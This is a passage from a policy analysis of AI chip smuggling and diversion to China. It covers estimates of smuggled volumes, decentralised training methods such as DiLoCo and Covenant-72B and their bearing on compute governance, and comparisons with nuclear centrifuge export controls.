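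The second company, Aivres, builds servers with Nvidia chips. It used the name of its Chinese parent, Inspur, until the United States put Inspur companies in China on a blacklist in March 2023. Aivres is not on the list. According to a New York Times analysis of trade records cited by CBS, Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, including about $3 billion of computers with Blackwell chips. The computers went to Megaspeed and Aolani, two companies operating in Malaysia that provided cloud services to the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance.

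In that arrangement, the chips stay in Malaysia and the Chinese customers use them over a network. If the documents name the real buyer and location, the goods have not been diverted, even though they may serve the same Chinese company that would otherwise have looked for smuggled servers. Aivres's $3 billion in Blackwell exports exceeded Company-1's total spending on Super Micro servers, and even a perfectly enforced ban on smuggling would not have stopped this supply.

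Investigators may still find that some of these transactions were unlawful. The Justice Department is investigating whether Megaspeed evaded the controls to obtain chips for use by China, and the US government blacklisted the company in November 2026. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. A data centre's owner can declare one group of remote customers and serve another, or move servers after an inspection, so a lawful lease can become a form of diversion without any change to the original sales papers.

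Sales statistics are a poor guide to which of these arrangements a company has used. Nvidia used to classify its revenue by customers' billing addresses. Under that method, China accounted for 13 per cent of its 2024 chip sales and Singapore for 18 per cent. In November 2025 it began classifying revenue by the location of customers' headquarters, which added $7.9 billion to the 2024 sales attributed to companies based in China. That increase includes lawful purchases, such as less powerful chips that needed no special licence and chips for use in other countries, so it is not a measure of smuggling.

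Whether a sale is legal can also depend on its date. Until November 2026, Aivres could send a controlled server to an eligible company in Malaysia without a licence. Under the new remote-access rule, a similar sale generally needs one. A supplier can apply for a licence, but if it hid its Chinese customers to avoid applying, it would be making the same false statement about the end user that prosecutors allege in the smuggling cases.

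## Estimates of how many chips get through

Researchers have to use the cases that prosecutors and journalists have found to estimate how many chips get through, because Chinese buyers have not opened their records and nobody outside China knows how many chips they set out to buy. Inspectors in the Libyan case could compare what A.Q. Khan's network had delivered with the full order because Libya gave them access to its records.

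The most detailed estimate is in *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies AI computing power. The paper gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, and a 90 per cent chance that the true number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

### From known cases to a total

Epoch AI separately estimated how many smuggled chips leave the lawful supply chain and how many are later sold in China. The two estimates should roughly agree because they describe the same chips, and adding them would count those chips twice.

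For the first estimate, the researchers listed cases from 2024 and 2025 in which prosecutors or journalists alleged that chips had been diverted or had gone missing, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The list comes to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two companies account for almost nine-tenths of it. Super Micro's sales to Company-1 account for 141,000 H100-equivalents, assuming about half the chips were B200s, which are much faster than H100s. Megaspeed, the cloud company under investigation in the United States, accounts for another 111,000. Its figure is based on the difference between the at least 136,000 Nvidia chips it had reportedly imported and the roughly 86,000 that Nvidia could find at its sites.

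Missing chips have not necessarily gone to China, so the model uses a range of zero to 50,000 chips for Megaspeed. For Super Micro, the range is $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion worth of servers, because the indictment alleges that most of Company-1's purchases went to China. The researchers also apply a general discount for false or exaggerated reports.

They then divide the result by a detection rate, the share of all diversion that has come to light. Suppose that 150,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases really reached China. If investigators and journalists detect a quarter of the flow, the total is 600,000. If they detect a tenth, it is 1.5 million, and if they detect four-fifths, it is less than 190,000. Nobody knows the true detection rate, so the model uses Monte Carlo simulation, repeating the calculation many times with different plausible values for each uncertain input. The results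 for this side of the model have a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. Sellers are fairly easy to find because they advertise, and Chinese law does not forbid them to sell chips under US export controls. In 2024 The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors and The New York Times almost 100 shops. The estimate uses a range of 38 to 150 sellers for that year and 20 to 200 for 2025, when fewer reporters counted them. A typical seller might handle about 200 to 12,000 chips a year.

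The researchers set a higher ceiling for April to July 2025, when the United States blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for China. The Financial Times found that more than $1 billion worth of banned chips entered China in those months. Finansavisen's *Smugles for milliarder* (2025), a Norwegian summary of that investigation, reports that one company in Anhui province, registered only in February, sold almost $400 million worth. Some Chinese companies probably arrange their own imports without a seller, so the model adds an allowance for them. The resale estimate has a median of about 700,000 and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

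Epoch AI averages the diversion and resale estimates, giving more weight to diversion because indictments contain firmer numbers. Both estimates have a long tail of very high values, and averaging them pulls the combined median up to 660,000, closer to the resale figure than to the more heavily weighted diversion figure. Averaging also narrows the range, since an extreme value from one estimate is usually averaged with an ordinary value from the other. That narrowing is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are largely unrelated.

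### The detection rate

The detection rate matters more than any other input on the diversion side, and it has the least evidence behind it. The researchers based their median of about 25 per cent partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, in which investigators detect about a quarter and a third of cases respectively. They argue that chip smuggling resembles these crimes more than it resembles drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender exposes earlier sales. The Super Micro case fits that argument because the charges covered two years of purchases. However, tax authorities can estimate how much evasion they usually miss by auditing a random sample of taxpayers, and no one has done the same for Chinese data centres.

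Epoch AI also gives inconsistent figures for the top of the range, 80 per cent in the main text and 60 per cent in a note. The difference mainly affects the low end of the estimate. In the example above, a rate of 60 per cent would give 250,000 H100-equivalents instead of 190,000.

The resale estimate reaches a similar result without using this rate, which is some reassurance. But the resale estimate is weak in another way, because a seller who handles 200 chips a year may look much the same online as one who handles 12,000.

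### A third of China's computing power

The median of 660,000 is about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power and roughly a third of China's. China's total covers only chips inside the country, whether lawfully imported, made in China or smuggled. Smuggled chips would be about a fifth of that total at the low end of the range and more than half at the high end.

Neither number includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, estimates in *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* that rented capacity makes up two-fifths of the AI computing power China uses. If both estimates are right, smuggled chips supply a third of the remaining three-fifths, or about a fifth of all the computing power available to Chinese companies. This is only a rough guide because the two estimates come from different models, but it explains how one commentator can say smuggling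 provides a third of China's supply and another can say a fifth, even if they agree on the number of chips.

### Earlier estimates

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist made the first widely cited estimate of how many AI chips are smuggled to China, for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) gives their range for 2024 as 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, with a median of about 140,000.

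As one check, Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Where sellers gave their stock, server listings averaged about 1,200 chips and listings for separate cards averaged about 400. This implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024 (CNAS 2025), but Grunewald and Fist called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can advertise chips they only hope to obtain, and two sellers can advertise the same chips.

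Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at ChinaTalk, later extended their work to 2025. Epoch AI compared both estimates with its own, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets:

| Year and unit | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | Grunewald and Fist: 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) |
| 2024, H100-equivalents | Grunewald and Fist: 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
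| 2025, chips | Zakaria: 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000) | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) |
| 2025, H100-equivalents | Zakaria: 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1,289,000) |

The estimates differ by about a quarter to a third in the number of chips but by about half in H100-equivalents, so much of the disagreement is about which models the smugglers carried. For 2024, Epoch's researchers assumed that about 83 per cent of the chips were H100s or H200s, while the earlier work assumed about 67 per cent and included more of the older A100s. For 2025, Epoch's researchers assumed that about half were Blackwell chips, citing the Super Micro indictment and the Financial Times.

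The overlap between the ranges is weaker confirmation than it would be if the estimates were independent. Zakaria started from Grunewald and Fist's 2024 estimate, and Epoch's resale model uses that estimate's assumptions about the number of sellers and their sales. If Grunewald and Fist misjudged how much a typical seller handles, the later estimates are probably off partly for the same reason.

### Planned data centres in western China

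Bloomberg reporters found plans for 39 data centres, mostly in Xinjiang and Qinghai, that were to use more than 115,000 H100s and H200s, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. One Chinese energy company, Nyocor, planned to install 250 H100 servers in its first phase, or about 2,000 chips. The Decoder notes that the project documents did not explain how the owners would obtain the chips.

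If each chip counts as one H100-equivalent, the plans come to about 17 per cent of Epoch's median. But the plans describe what the developers wanted, and a developer may list the best-known chip in an application before finding a supplier. Bloomberg, as quoted by the link blog skybrian, said it had no evidence that China had amassed 115,000 banned chips or could do so. People familiar with the US investigations told Bloomberg they believed there were banned chips in China, but knew of no smuggling network able to obtain more than 100,000 and send them to one place.

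The later Super Micro charges make the figure of 115,000 chips easier to believe, since Epoch's researchers estimate that Company-1 bought about 80,000. But the charges do not show that anyone sent that many chips to Xinjiang. The 115,000 should not be added to the other estimates, because Epoch may have already counted some of those chips and others may never have arrived.

### The share that prosecutions reveal

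A purchase order in the case against Greg Lui helps compare the American prosecutions with these totals. It was for 27 servers at a total price of about $7.6 million, or about $35,000 a chip if each server held the usual eight H100s.

Prosecutors' figures for four cases add up to about $974 million: $510 million for Super Micro, $300 million for Lui's company Earthmade, $160 million for Hao Global and $3.9 million for Janford Realtor. The total excludes the $170 million Thai order because it was never delivered, and the Taiwanese case because it has no published value.

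This total includes only $510 million of the Super Micro sales. TechRadar's *The biggest heist of the US-China Chip War* also reports the full $2.5 billion, and counting all of it brings the four cases to about $2.96 billion.

| Super Micro sales counted | Total for four cases | Chips at $35,000 each | Share of low estimate (290,000) | Share of median (660,000) | Share of high estimate (1.6 million) |
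|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $510 million | $974 million | About 28,000 | 10% | 4% | 2% |
| $2.5 billion | $2.96 billion | About 84,000 | 29% | 13% | 5% |

The true figure for Super Micro probably lies between those in the two rows, if the indictment is right that most but not all of Company-1's servers went to China.

Converting dollars to chips at a single price gives only a rough count. At $35,000 each, Hao Global's $160 million would buy about 4,500 H100s, but that sum includes attempted exports. Epoch's researchers, relying on the plea agreement, count only 1,776 chips as having reached China. For Super Micro, the estimate is too low. The example converts $2.5 billion into about 71,000 chips and treats each as one H100, but Epoch's figure for the same sales is 141,000 H100-equivalents because so many of the chips were B200s. Using Epoch's figure raises the share in the second row from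 13 to about 23 per cent of the median.

The share falls sharply if it includes only proven cases, not charges. The 1,776 chips in Hao Global's plea agreement are about 0.3 per cent of the median estimate. Ting-Wei Sun's guilty plea does not establish how much of the $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers entered China.

The example also cannot show whether Epoch's detection rate is right. To calculate the median, the researchers scaled up the Super Micro and Hao Global cases on the assumption that most diversion goes undetected, so comparing the cases with that median partly recovers the assumption. A test would need a total from a source that does not depend on the prosecutions.

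### Trade records and newer claims

Customs statistics offer some evidence of smuggling, because the exporter's and importer's records of the same trade should roughly match. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises a September 2026 analysis in which China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, since a smuggler has more reason to hide a shipment from Malaysian officials than from Chinese ones.

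At $35,000 a chip, the $3.2 billion gap would be about 91,000 chips, or 14 per cent of the median. Some of the gap may have an ordinary cause, such as officials in the two countries classifying the same machines differently, and some may consist of servers already counted in the criminal cases. The method also covers only one route. Counts based on individual shipping documents miss even more. C4ADS (2026) used six months of records, included only chips that the documents named, and concluded that its findings almost certainly understated the flow.

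Claims published in November 2026 are much higher. Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion* describes an investigation by The Information, which alleges that a Megaspeed executive helped move 240,000 banned chips into China, mostly H100s and H200s. That is more than the 157,000 chips in Epoch's whole list of cases, and nearly five times the most its model allowed for Megaspeed. If investigators confirm the claim, Epoch's estimate will probably have to rise, though not in proportion, because a large new case adds to the known chips but also means that a larger share of the flow is known.

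The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that China has received restricted Nvidia hardware that draws more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converts this to 1.5 million chips if all were B200s, or about 2.1 million if all were H200s. Converted to H100-equivalents, either count would exceed the top of Epoch's range, although the SemiAnalysis figure may include chips that arrived in 2026. Both counts assume that the 1.5 gigawatts covers only the chips. If it also covers the rest of each server and its cooling, there would be far fewer chips. SemiAnalysis has not published a chip count, so outsiders cannot tell what the figure covers.

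In *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models*, Fernholz attributes to Epoch a figure of about two million smuggled chips for 2024 and 2025. The April report does not support that figure. Its median estimate for those years is 466,000 chips, and the top of its range is about 1.1 million.

In July 2025 a rack of B200s sold in China for about $500,000, about 50 per cent above the American price. By November 2026 sellers were asking up to $3 million for a B300 server that costs about $550,000 in the United States, according to 24 Chasa's *Чипове на Nvidia за $3 млн. стигат до Китай през подставени фирми*, a Bulgarian summary of a New York Post report. These are asking prices for different models, and China's own restrictions on Nvidia imports may have pushed them up. Still, the wider gap suggests that smugglers are finding it harder to meet demand for the newest chips,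 even if the total already in China is higher than Epoch estimated.

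## How pooling by software makes chips unlike centrifuge parts

An estimate in H100-equivalents adds up chips from hundreds of separate sales. The total is useful because each AI server works on arrival and its owner can pool separately held chips, using software and a network to make them work on one task. A count of centrifuge parts from different workshops would be much less useful, since a centrifuge that lacks one essential part cannot enrich uranium.

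### Complete servers and incomplete machines

Libya received a large delivery of centrifuge components but no rotors, so it could not use them to enrich uranium. The 27 servers that Greg Lui allegedly ordered would have been far more useful to their final buyer. At the usual eight chips per server, the order comes to 216 usable H100s, and a buyer who received only nine servers would still have 72.

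The buyer also needs a building with enough electricity and cooling, and technicians to connect the machines, but an ordinary data centre already has these. With 216 H100s, a company can run or adapt existing models, or train one of moderate size, but it can't train one of the largest models in a reasonable time.

A chip delivery is therefore useful roughly in proportion to its size. Centrifuge parts are useless for enrichment until the buyer has every essential type, so an official who blocks the supply of rotors can make all the buyer's casings and motors useless. But if customs officers stop a tenth of a buyer's servers, the rest still work.

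The contrast is weaker for finished enrichment plants, because a state can build several small ones and combine their output. The 500 used centrifuges that Iran bought in the 1990s could have made about a quarter of the material for one bomb in a year, so four plants of that size could have made enough for one. But each plant would need a full set of working machines, the piping to join them and its own supply of uranium. The state would also have to move the enriched uranium to one place, and inspectors can weigh it, sample it and notice if some is missing. Data centres that share a training task exchange only numbers, over cables.

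An appendix to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares data centres with enrichment facilities. Both are expensive to build, have outputs with safe and harmful uses, and have quantitative measures of quality, such as the level of enrichment. These similarities are between finished facilities and don't extend to goods in transit, where interdiction takes place.

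### How low-communication training works

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. In ordinary training, each chip processes a small batch of text and works out how the parameters should change. The chips then combine their results so they all start the next batch with the same parameters. They do this several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, so developers put the chips in one building and join them with very fast cables.

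Ordinary internet connections are much too slow for separate sites to exchange full results after every batch of training. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a model with 671 billion parameters this way would take about 5,000 years at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second.

Low-communication training avoids the problem by making the exchanges rare. Each site starts with an identical copy of the model and its own share of the training text. It trains its copy alone for a fixed number of steps, often between 30 and 500, then sends a compressed summary of how its parameters have changed. The sites, or a central computer, average these summaries and use the result to update the shared model. Each site then starts the next round from the updated model.

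If θ stands for the shared parameters at the start of a round, and θ₁, θ₂ and so on for the parameters at each of n sites at the end of it, the change at site i is

dᵢ = θᵢ − θ

and the shared model for the next round is

θ(new) = θ + α × (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

The number α sets how far the shared model moves in the direction of the sites' average change. When α is 1, the new model is the average of the sites' models. Suppose a parameter starts the round at 0.50, and one site changes it to 0.56 and another to 0.52. The average change is 0.04, so the parameter becomes 0.54 if α is 1 and 0.52 if α is 0.5. Some versions also add momentum, which carries part of the previous rounds' movement into the current one.

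This saving can make the resulting model worse. Each copy learns from different text, so the copies drift apart between exchanges, and their average differs from the model that ordinary training would have produced. The drift tends to grow with the number of sites and the time between exchanges. Most of the research since 2023 has tried to measure how much worse the resulting model is.

### Experiments from 2023 to 2025

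Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave the method its best-known form in *DiLoCo* (2023), short for distributed low-communication training. In their main experiment, they trained a 150-million-parameter model in the ordinary way for 24,000 steps, then trained eight copies of it for another 64,000 steps each, with the copies exchanging updates every 500 steps.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so a lower number is better. DiLoCo reached 15.02. Ordinary training with the same time, data and computing power reached 15.30, even though its chips communicated 500 times as often. A third version made eight times as many updates one after another and reached 14.72, but took eight times as long. When DiLoCo exchanged updates every 1,000 steps instead of every 50, its perplexity rose by only 2.9 per cent.

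These models were small, with at most 400 million parameters. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) tested whether the method would work for bigger ones in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. They trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters with one, two, four and eight copies. They used the results to predict the best settings for models of 4 billion and 10 billion parameters, and then trained those models as a test.

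The experiments measured loss, which, like perplexity, is a score of prediction errors. At 10 billion parameters, loss was 0.19 per cent lower than in ordinary training with two copies and 0.29 per cent higher with four. With eight copies, it was 3.9 per cent higher for the smallest model and 1.1 per cent higher for the model with 2.4 billion parameters. Training in separate copies therefore did less harm to the results of larger models, though adding copies made the results worse.

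Charles and colleagues calculated their training times for idealised networks, without connecting distant data centres. They also simulated the connection speeds that much larger models would need. For a model of 405 billion parameters, ordinary training needs about 127 gigabits a second between sites to keep the chips computing half the time, but 2 gigabits a second is enough if the sites exchange data every 100 steps.

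A 1 per cent penalty is more serious than it looks, because loss falls very slowly as developers add computing power. Using the same data, Epoch AI calculates that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the computing power. If the pattern continued, 10,000 sites would need six times as much computing power as one site to produce an equally good model. Epoch AI calls that extrapolation naive, because nobody has tested anything close to 10,000 copies. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) extends earlier simulations to multiple sites with slower connections and longer delays.

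### Covenant-72B

The largest well-documented training run over the internet produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion parameters. The paper *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the developers let anyone with suitable hardware join and coordinated the work through a cryptocurrency network that rewarded useful contributions. Each participant needed at least eight B200s, enough to hold and train a full copy of the model. A program tested whether each update improved the model and chose up to 20 participants a round. On average, about 17 contributed in each round, and at least 70 took part over the whole run.

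Participants trained for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, then exchanged updates. To keep the updates small, each participant sent only the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096 and rounded them heavily. It stored what it had left out and added most of it to the next round's changes, so that small but persistent changes were eventually sent. The compressed updates were more than 146 times smaller than full ones.

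An exchange took about 70 seconds, so the chips spent about 94.5 per cent of the time computing. In INTELLECT-1, an earlier run over the internet with a model of 10 billion parameters, the figure was about 82 per cent.

Lidin and colleagues describe download speeds of at most 500 megabits a second. Their compression figures imply that one update is about 2 gigabytes, so in a full round each participant downloads about 38 gigabytes from the other 19, which would take ten minutes at that speed. The figures roughly agree if the limit applied separately to each of a participant's eight chips, which would mean about 4 gigabits a second for the whole machine. A data centre can easily provide that, but most homes and small offices can't.

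Covenant-72B performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023 after training it on almost twice as much text. Covenant-72B scored 67.1 to Llama 2's 65.6 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 80.6 to Llama 2's 84.3 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning.

The comparison is weak evidence of how much the training method reduced quality, because the two models learned from different data. In a short final stage, the Covenant developers switched to better text, including instructions and worked mathematics, and the MMLU score rose from 62.5 to 67.1. Without that stage, the score would have been below Llama 2's. A stricter test would be to train the same model on the same text in one data centre, which would cost about as much as the original run.

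Another company disputes Covenant's claim to have made the largest run of this kind. 0G Labs (2026) claimed in a press release that it trained a model of 107 billion parameters in July 2025, over connections of 1 gigabit a second, using technology developed with China Mobile, a large Chinese telecommunications company. It also said it would retrain the model in public and release it. Until it does, there is much less public evidence for its claim than for Covenant's, because anyone can download and test the Covenant model. China Mobile's involvement still suggests that knowledge of these methods is not confined to American laboratories.

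### Unreliable sites and mixed chips

In early versions of DiLoCo, all the sites had to finish a round before any could start the next, so one slow or broken site held up the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement. A central computer updates the shared model with whatever results have arrived, and gives more weight to sites that have processed more text. Sites exchange the model in pieces while they go on training, and a site that drops out can catch up later.

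The Google team tested the method with eight groups of chips and models of up to 9 billion parameters, and found that the results matched ordinary training. They also simulated a system of 1.2 million chips in which each chip failed about once a year, so that one failed roughly every 26 seconds. The new method kept the simulated system doing useful work 88 per cent of the time. With ordinary training, the figure was 58 per cent if training could continue without the failed groups, and 27 per cent if it could not. The real experiments used thousands of chips at most.

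*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that Google also tried the method over long distances, training a model of 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States with connections of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. The run was more than 20 times faster than conventional methods would have been over those connections. In another experiment, Google combined two generations of its own AI chips without making the model worse, although the slowest groups were 18 per cent slower than the fastest.

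Both results are relevant to diverted chips, which reach buyers in batches of different models. A company with some H100s and some B200s could use them in the same training run. If officers seized the equipment at one site, the other sites could continue with less computing power. But Google owned all the sites in its experiments and could choose and repair the equipment. The Covenant run had independent participants, though they worked openly and could ask one another for help.

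| Experiment | Largest model | Separate copies | Steps between exchanges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023 | 400 million parameters | 8 in the main test | 500 | Slightly better than ordinary training with the same computing |
| Charles and colleagues, 2025 | 10 billion | 1 to 8; up to 4 for the largest model | 30 | Slightly better with two copies, slightly worse with four |
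| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72.7 billion | Up to 20 | 30 | Similar to a 2023 model trained on different data |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 2026 | 9 billion in the main tests; 12 billion across four regions | 8 in the main tests | 24 for each piece of the model | About equal to ordinary training |

In all of these experiments, each site has to hold a full copy of the model while training it, so a site too small for that cannot take part. The largest models need many more than eight chips for a single copy. Some researchers therefore divide the model so that each site handles only some of its layers. According to Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion article by an advocate of such projects, the company Pluralis trained a model of 8 billion parameters this way in June 2026, on thousands of processors that included gaming hardware. That model is about a ninth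 the size of Covenant-72B, so splitting a model over the internet is less well tested than giving each site a full copy.

### The gap between Covenant and the largest models

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token (a word or part of a word). Covenant-72B has 72.7 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, so its training took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations.

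Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, had the largest training run with a published estimate. Epoch AI estimates that it took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly a thousand times as many as Covenant. Developers rarely publish such figures, so outsiders infer them from costs, hardware and test scores. Epoch AI labels its estimate for another large model, Claude Opus 4, "speculative". Grok 4 dates from 2025, and the computing used for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so the gap between Covenant and the largest models by late 2026 is probably more than a thousandfold.

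Internet training has been growing faster, from a much lower base. In December 2025 Epoch AI found that the largest internet training runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks this is unlikely before 2030. It expects the technical problems to be manageable, but its main doubt is whether the projects can gather enough chips from volunteers and small companies.

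That doubt applies less to a buyer who already has the chips. An H100 can do about 1,000 trillion operations a second at the precision commonly used in training, and a well-run project might achieve 40 per cent of that. At this rate, the 216 chips in Lui's order would need about two months to do as much computing as the whole Covenant run, and they could do it in one room without exchanging data over the internet. Covenant is good evidence that scattered machines can work together, but it used a modest amount of computing even compared with a single alleged smuggling order.

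By the same rough arithmetic, about 145,000 H100s could complete a run as large as Grok 4's in 100 days. That is less than a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China. Those chips probably belong to many competing companies that already use them for other work. Software can connect the chips, but the owners would still need a reason to lend them.

### Where pooling matters

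Pooling makes the most sense where the host government would try to stop a large data centre, for example because it had agreed to enforce American controls or signed a future treaty limiting AI training. Its officials could look for big buildings and unusually high electricity use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that this kind of oversight weakens as training across sites improves, and warns that if progress continues, the ability to detect the largest training runs by their physical signs could erode within a decade.

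Many proposals for regulating AI rely on this visibility. Under the US remote-access rule of November 2026, however, sites that share work over a network count together towards the licensing threshold, so a company that divides its work among several data centres is still covered. Officials may find it harder, though, to see that the sites belong together.

Most of the diverted chips in the known cases were headed for China, where the government has little reason to look for them on America's behalf. Dealers there advertise the chips openly, and a data centre owner can buy servers from ten sellers, put them in one hall and connect them with fast cables. This works because the servers are complete and interchangeable, and it doesn't require low-communication training.

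Owners who have the choice generally prefer a single site. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI describes how developers could spread a very large run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but expects them to build single sites of several gigawatts first. Even Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-1, which promotes training over the internet, trained its later and larger INTELLECT-3 in a centralised setting.

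Pooling could still help in China if a company had filled one building or could not get more electricity for it, in which case it would probably link a few large data centres. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this arrangement from decentralised training, which uses many small and often independent sites. In the experiments by Charles and colleagues, training with two copies of a large model did as well as ordinary training, but the loss of quality grew with four copies and with eight. Two or three large data centres would probably lose little, and their owner could rent fast private connections between them. But a few large sites are much easier to find than hundreds of small ones, so this arrangement offers little to a company that has to hide.

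### Running finished models

Pooling adds little when a company wants to run an existing model. Each server can handle its own users' requests without exchanging data with other sites. Covenant-72B in its usual form takes up about 145 gigabytes, and a server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of chip memory, so one server can hold the whole model. The largest models may need several servers, but these can be at the same site.

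A buyer of diverted chips could therefore offer a commercial service, or supply an army with translation and image analysis, from small sites that never work together. Controls aimed only at large training clusters would miss this use even if pooling did not exist.

Reinforcement learning is a kind of training that resembles running a finished model. The model tries many problems, a program scores the answers, and the developers adjust the parameters to make good answers more likely. Most of the work is producing the answers, which a site can do alone with a copy of the model that is a few updates old. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way to train INTELLECT-2, starting from an existing model with 32 billion parameters. According to Epoch AI, the machines producing answers used four times as much computing power as those updating the model.

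Developers have relied more on reinforcement learning since 2024, so a growing part of their work may suit scattered chips. Reinforcement learning still needs a capable model to start from, but a Chinese company can download one or use its own. Diverted chips at many sites could therefore improve an existing model even if they could not train a new one. The results for INTELLECT-2 come from one fairly small model, so they do not show how well the method would work for the largest models.

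### More sites, more witnesses

Every additional site creates more opportunities for discovery, because somebody has to buy the servers, rent the space, pay for electricity and replace broken machines. A buyer would need about 670 orders the size of Lui's to assemble 145,000 H100s, and more to make up for the lower efficiency of training at many sites. Each order would leave invoices and payment records, and involve people who might talk.

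Informants and banks gave the authorities their first leads in some of the nuclear cases. A pooled training run needs continuing cooperation, because the staff at each site have to keep its machines working for weeks or months. A workshop in Khan's network could make and ship its parts and have nothing more to do with the project.

Those staff might not know whose model they were training, but they would probably recognise a restricted chip, whereas some of Khan's suppliers did not recognise centrifuge parts.

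Covenant had at least 70 participants and kept a public record of their contributions. This openness helped the project because new participants could find it and replace those who left. A secret project would have to recruit its sites privately and could not advertise for a replacement when one shut down. None of the published experiments has tried to train a model under those conditions, so their efficiency figures are probably optimistic for a hidden pool of smuggled chips.

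## Whether supply controls stop a programme or delay it

Suppliers and customs officers have never stopped every shipment of centrifuge parts or AI chips. A buyer that loses some shipments may give up, or may only be delayed a few years while it learns to make the goods itself. Nuclear scholars have long disagreed about which is more likely. Their arguments only partly apply to chips, which are harder to make than centrifuges but go out of date much sooner.

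### Kemp's study of centrifuge programmes

The best-known argument against relying on technology controls comes from R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who had advised the US State Department. Kemp (2014) argued in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that nearly all states could build the basic gas centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or materials that exporters could withhold. He drew on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on studies that the American and British governments had once kept secret. His research also included conversations with the technical directors of programmes in nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, according to the MIT News interview *3 Questions*.

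*Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, a summary of Kemp's article by Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, reports that thirteen of the twenty countries built enrichment facilities without outside help. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that Kemp found fourteen countries that had acquired centrifuges with "a minimum of technical and human resources". The counts may measure slightly different things, since a country can accept some help and still manage with a small team. On either count, programmes like Pakistan's and Libya's, which depended on foreign suppliers, were in the minority.

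Kemp's explanation is that ordinary workshops have steadily improved, while a centrifuge of 1960s design can still enrich uranium for a bomb. He told MIT News that the technical barrier gradually disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted its dual-use list only in 1992, so if Kemp is right, the widest controls came after most of the barrier had gone.

According to Jenkins, Kemp thinks controls force a state to develop its own machines and spend time correcting faults, and can keep it from building high-performance machines. Kemp also thinks a state must know how to run a research programme, and that Libya, and possibly Iraq, did not. Technology barriers can make that weakness worse. Libya's record fits this explanation, because by 2002 its engineers had had centrifuge drawings for eleven years without enriching any uranium.

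Kemp would put more effort into addressing the reasons states want nuclear weapons, such as fear of an enemy or a wish for status. He points out that most countries with the technology did not build a bomb, probably because they valued good relations with the United States and other opponents of proliferation.

### Albright on dependence on foreign suppliers

Albright, Stricker and Wood (2013), in *Future World of Illicit Nuclear Trade*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They found that strictly domestic production had been rare and thought that a developing country seeking its first centrifuges was unlikely to achieve it. They wrote before Kemp's 2014 article but were responding to a 2012 paper in which he made a similar case. They said that paper contained historical errors, understated the engineering problems and described foreign help inaccurately.

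Much of their evidence concerns how long programmes took, even with assistance.

| Country | Foreign help | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Captured German and Austrian engineers | Began this work in 1945; pilot plant running by early 1958; large plant in 1959 |
| Pakistan | Stolen European designs and experienced engineers | About ten years to an adequate plant; the first six cascades all failed within six months |
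| Sweden | No significant help | Worked from 1969 to 1979 without producing a functioning prototype |
| Brazil | German centrifuge experts | About nine years to a first plant of some 50 poorly performing machines |
| Iran | Designs and machines from Khan's network | Began in 1985; first plant in the early 2000s |

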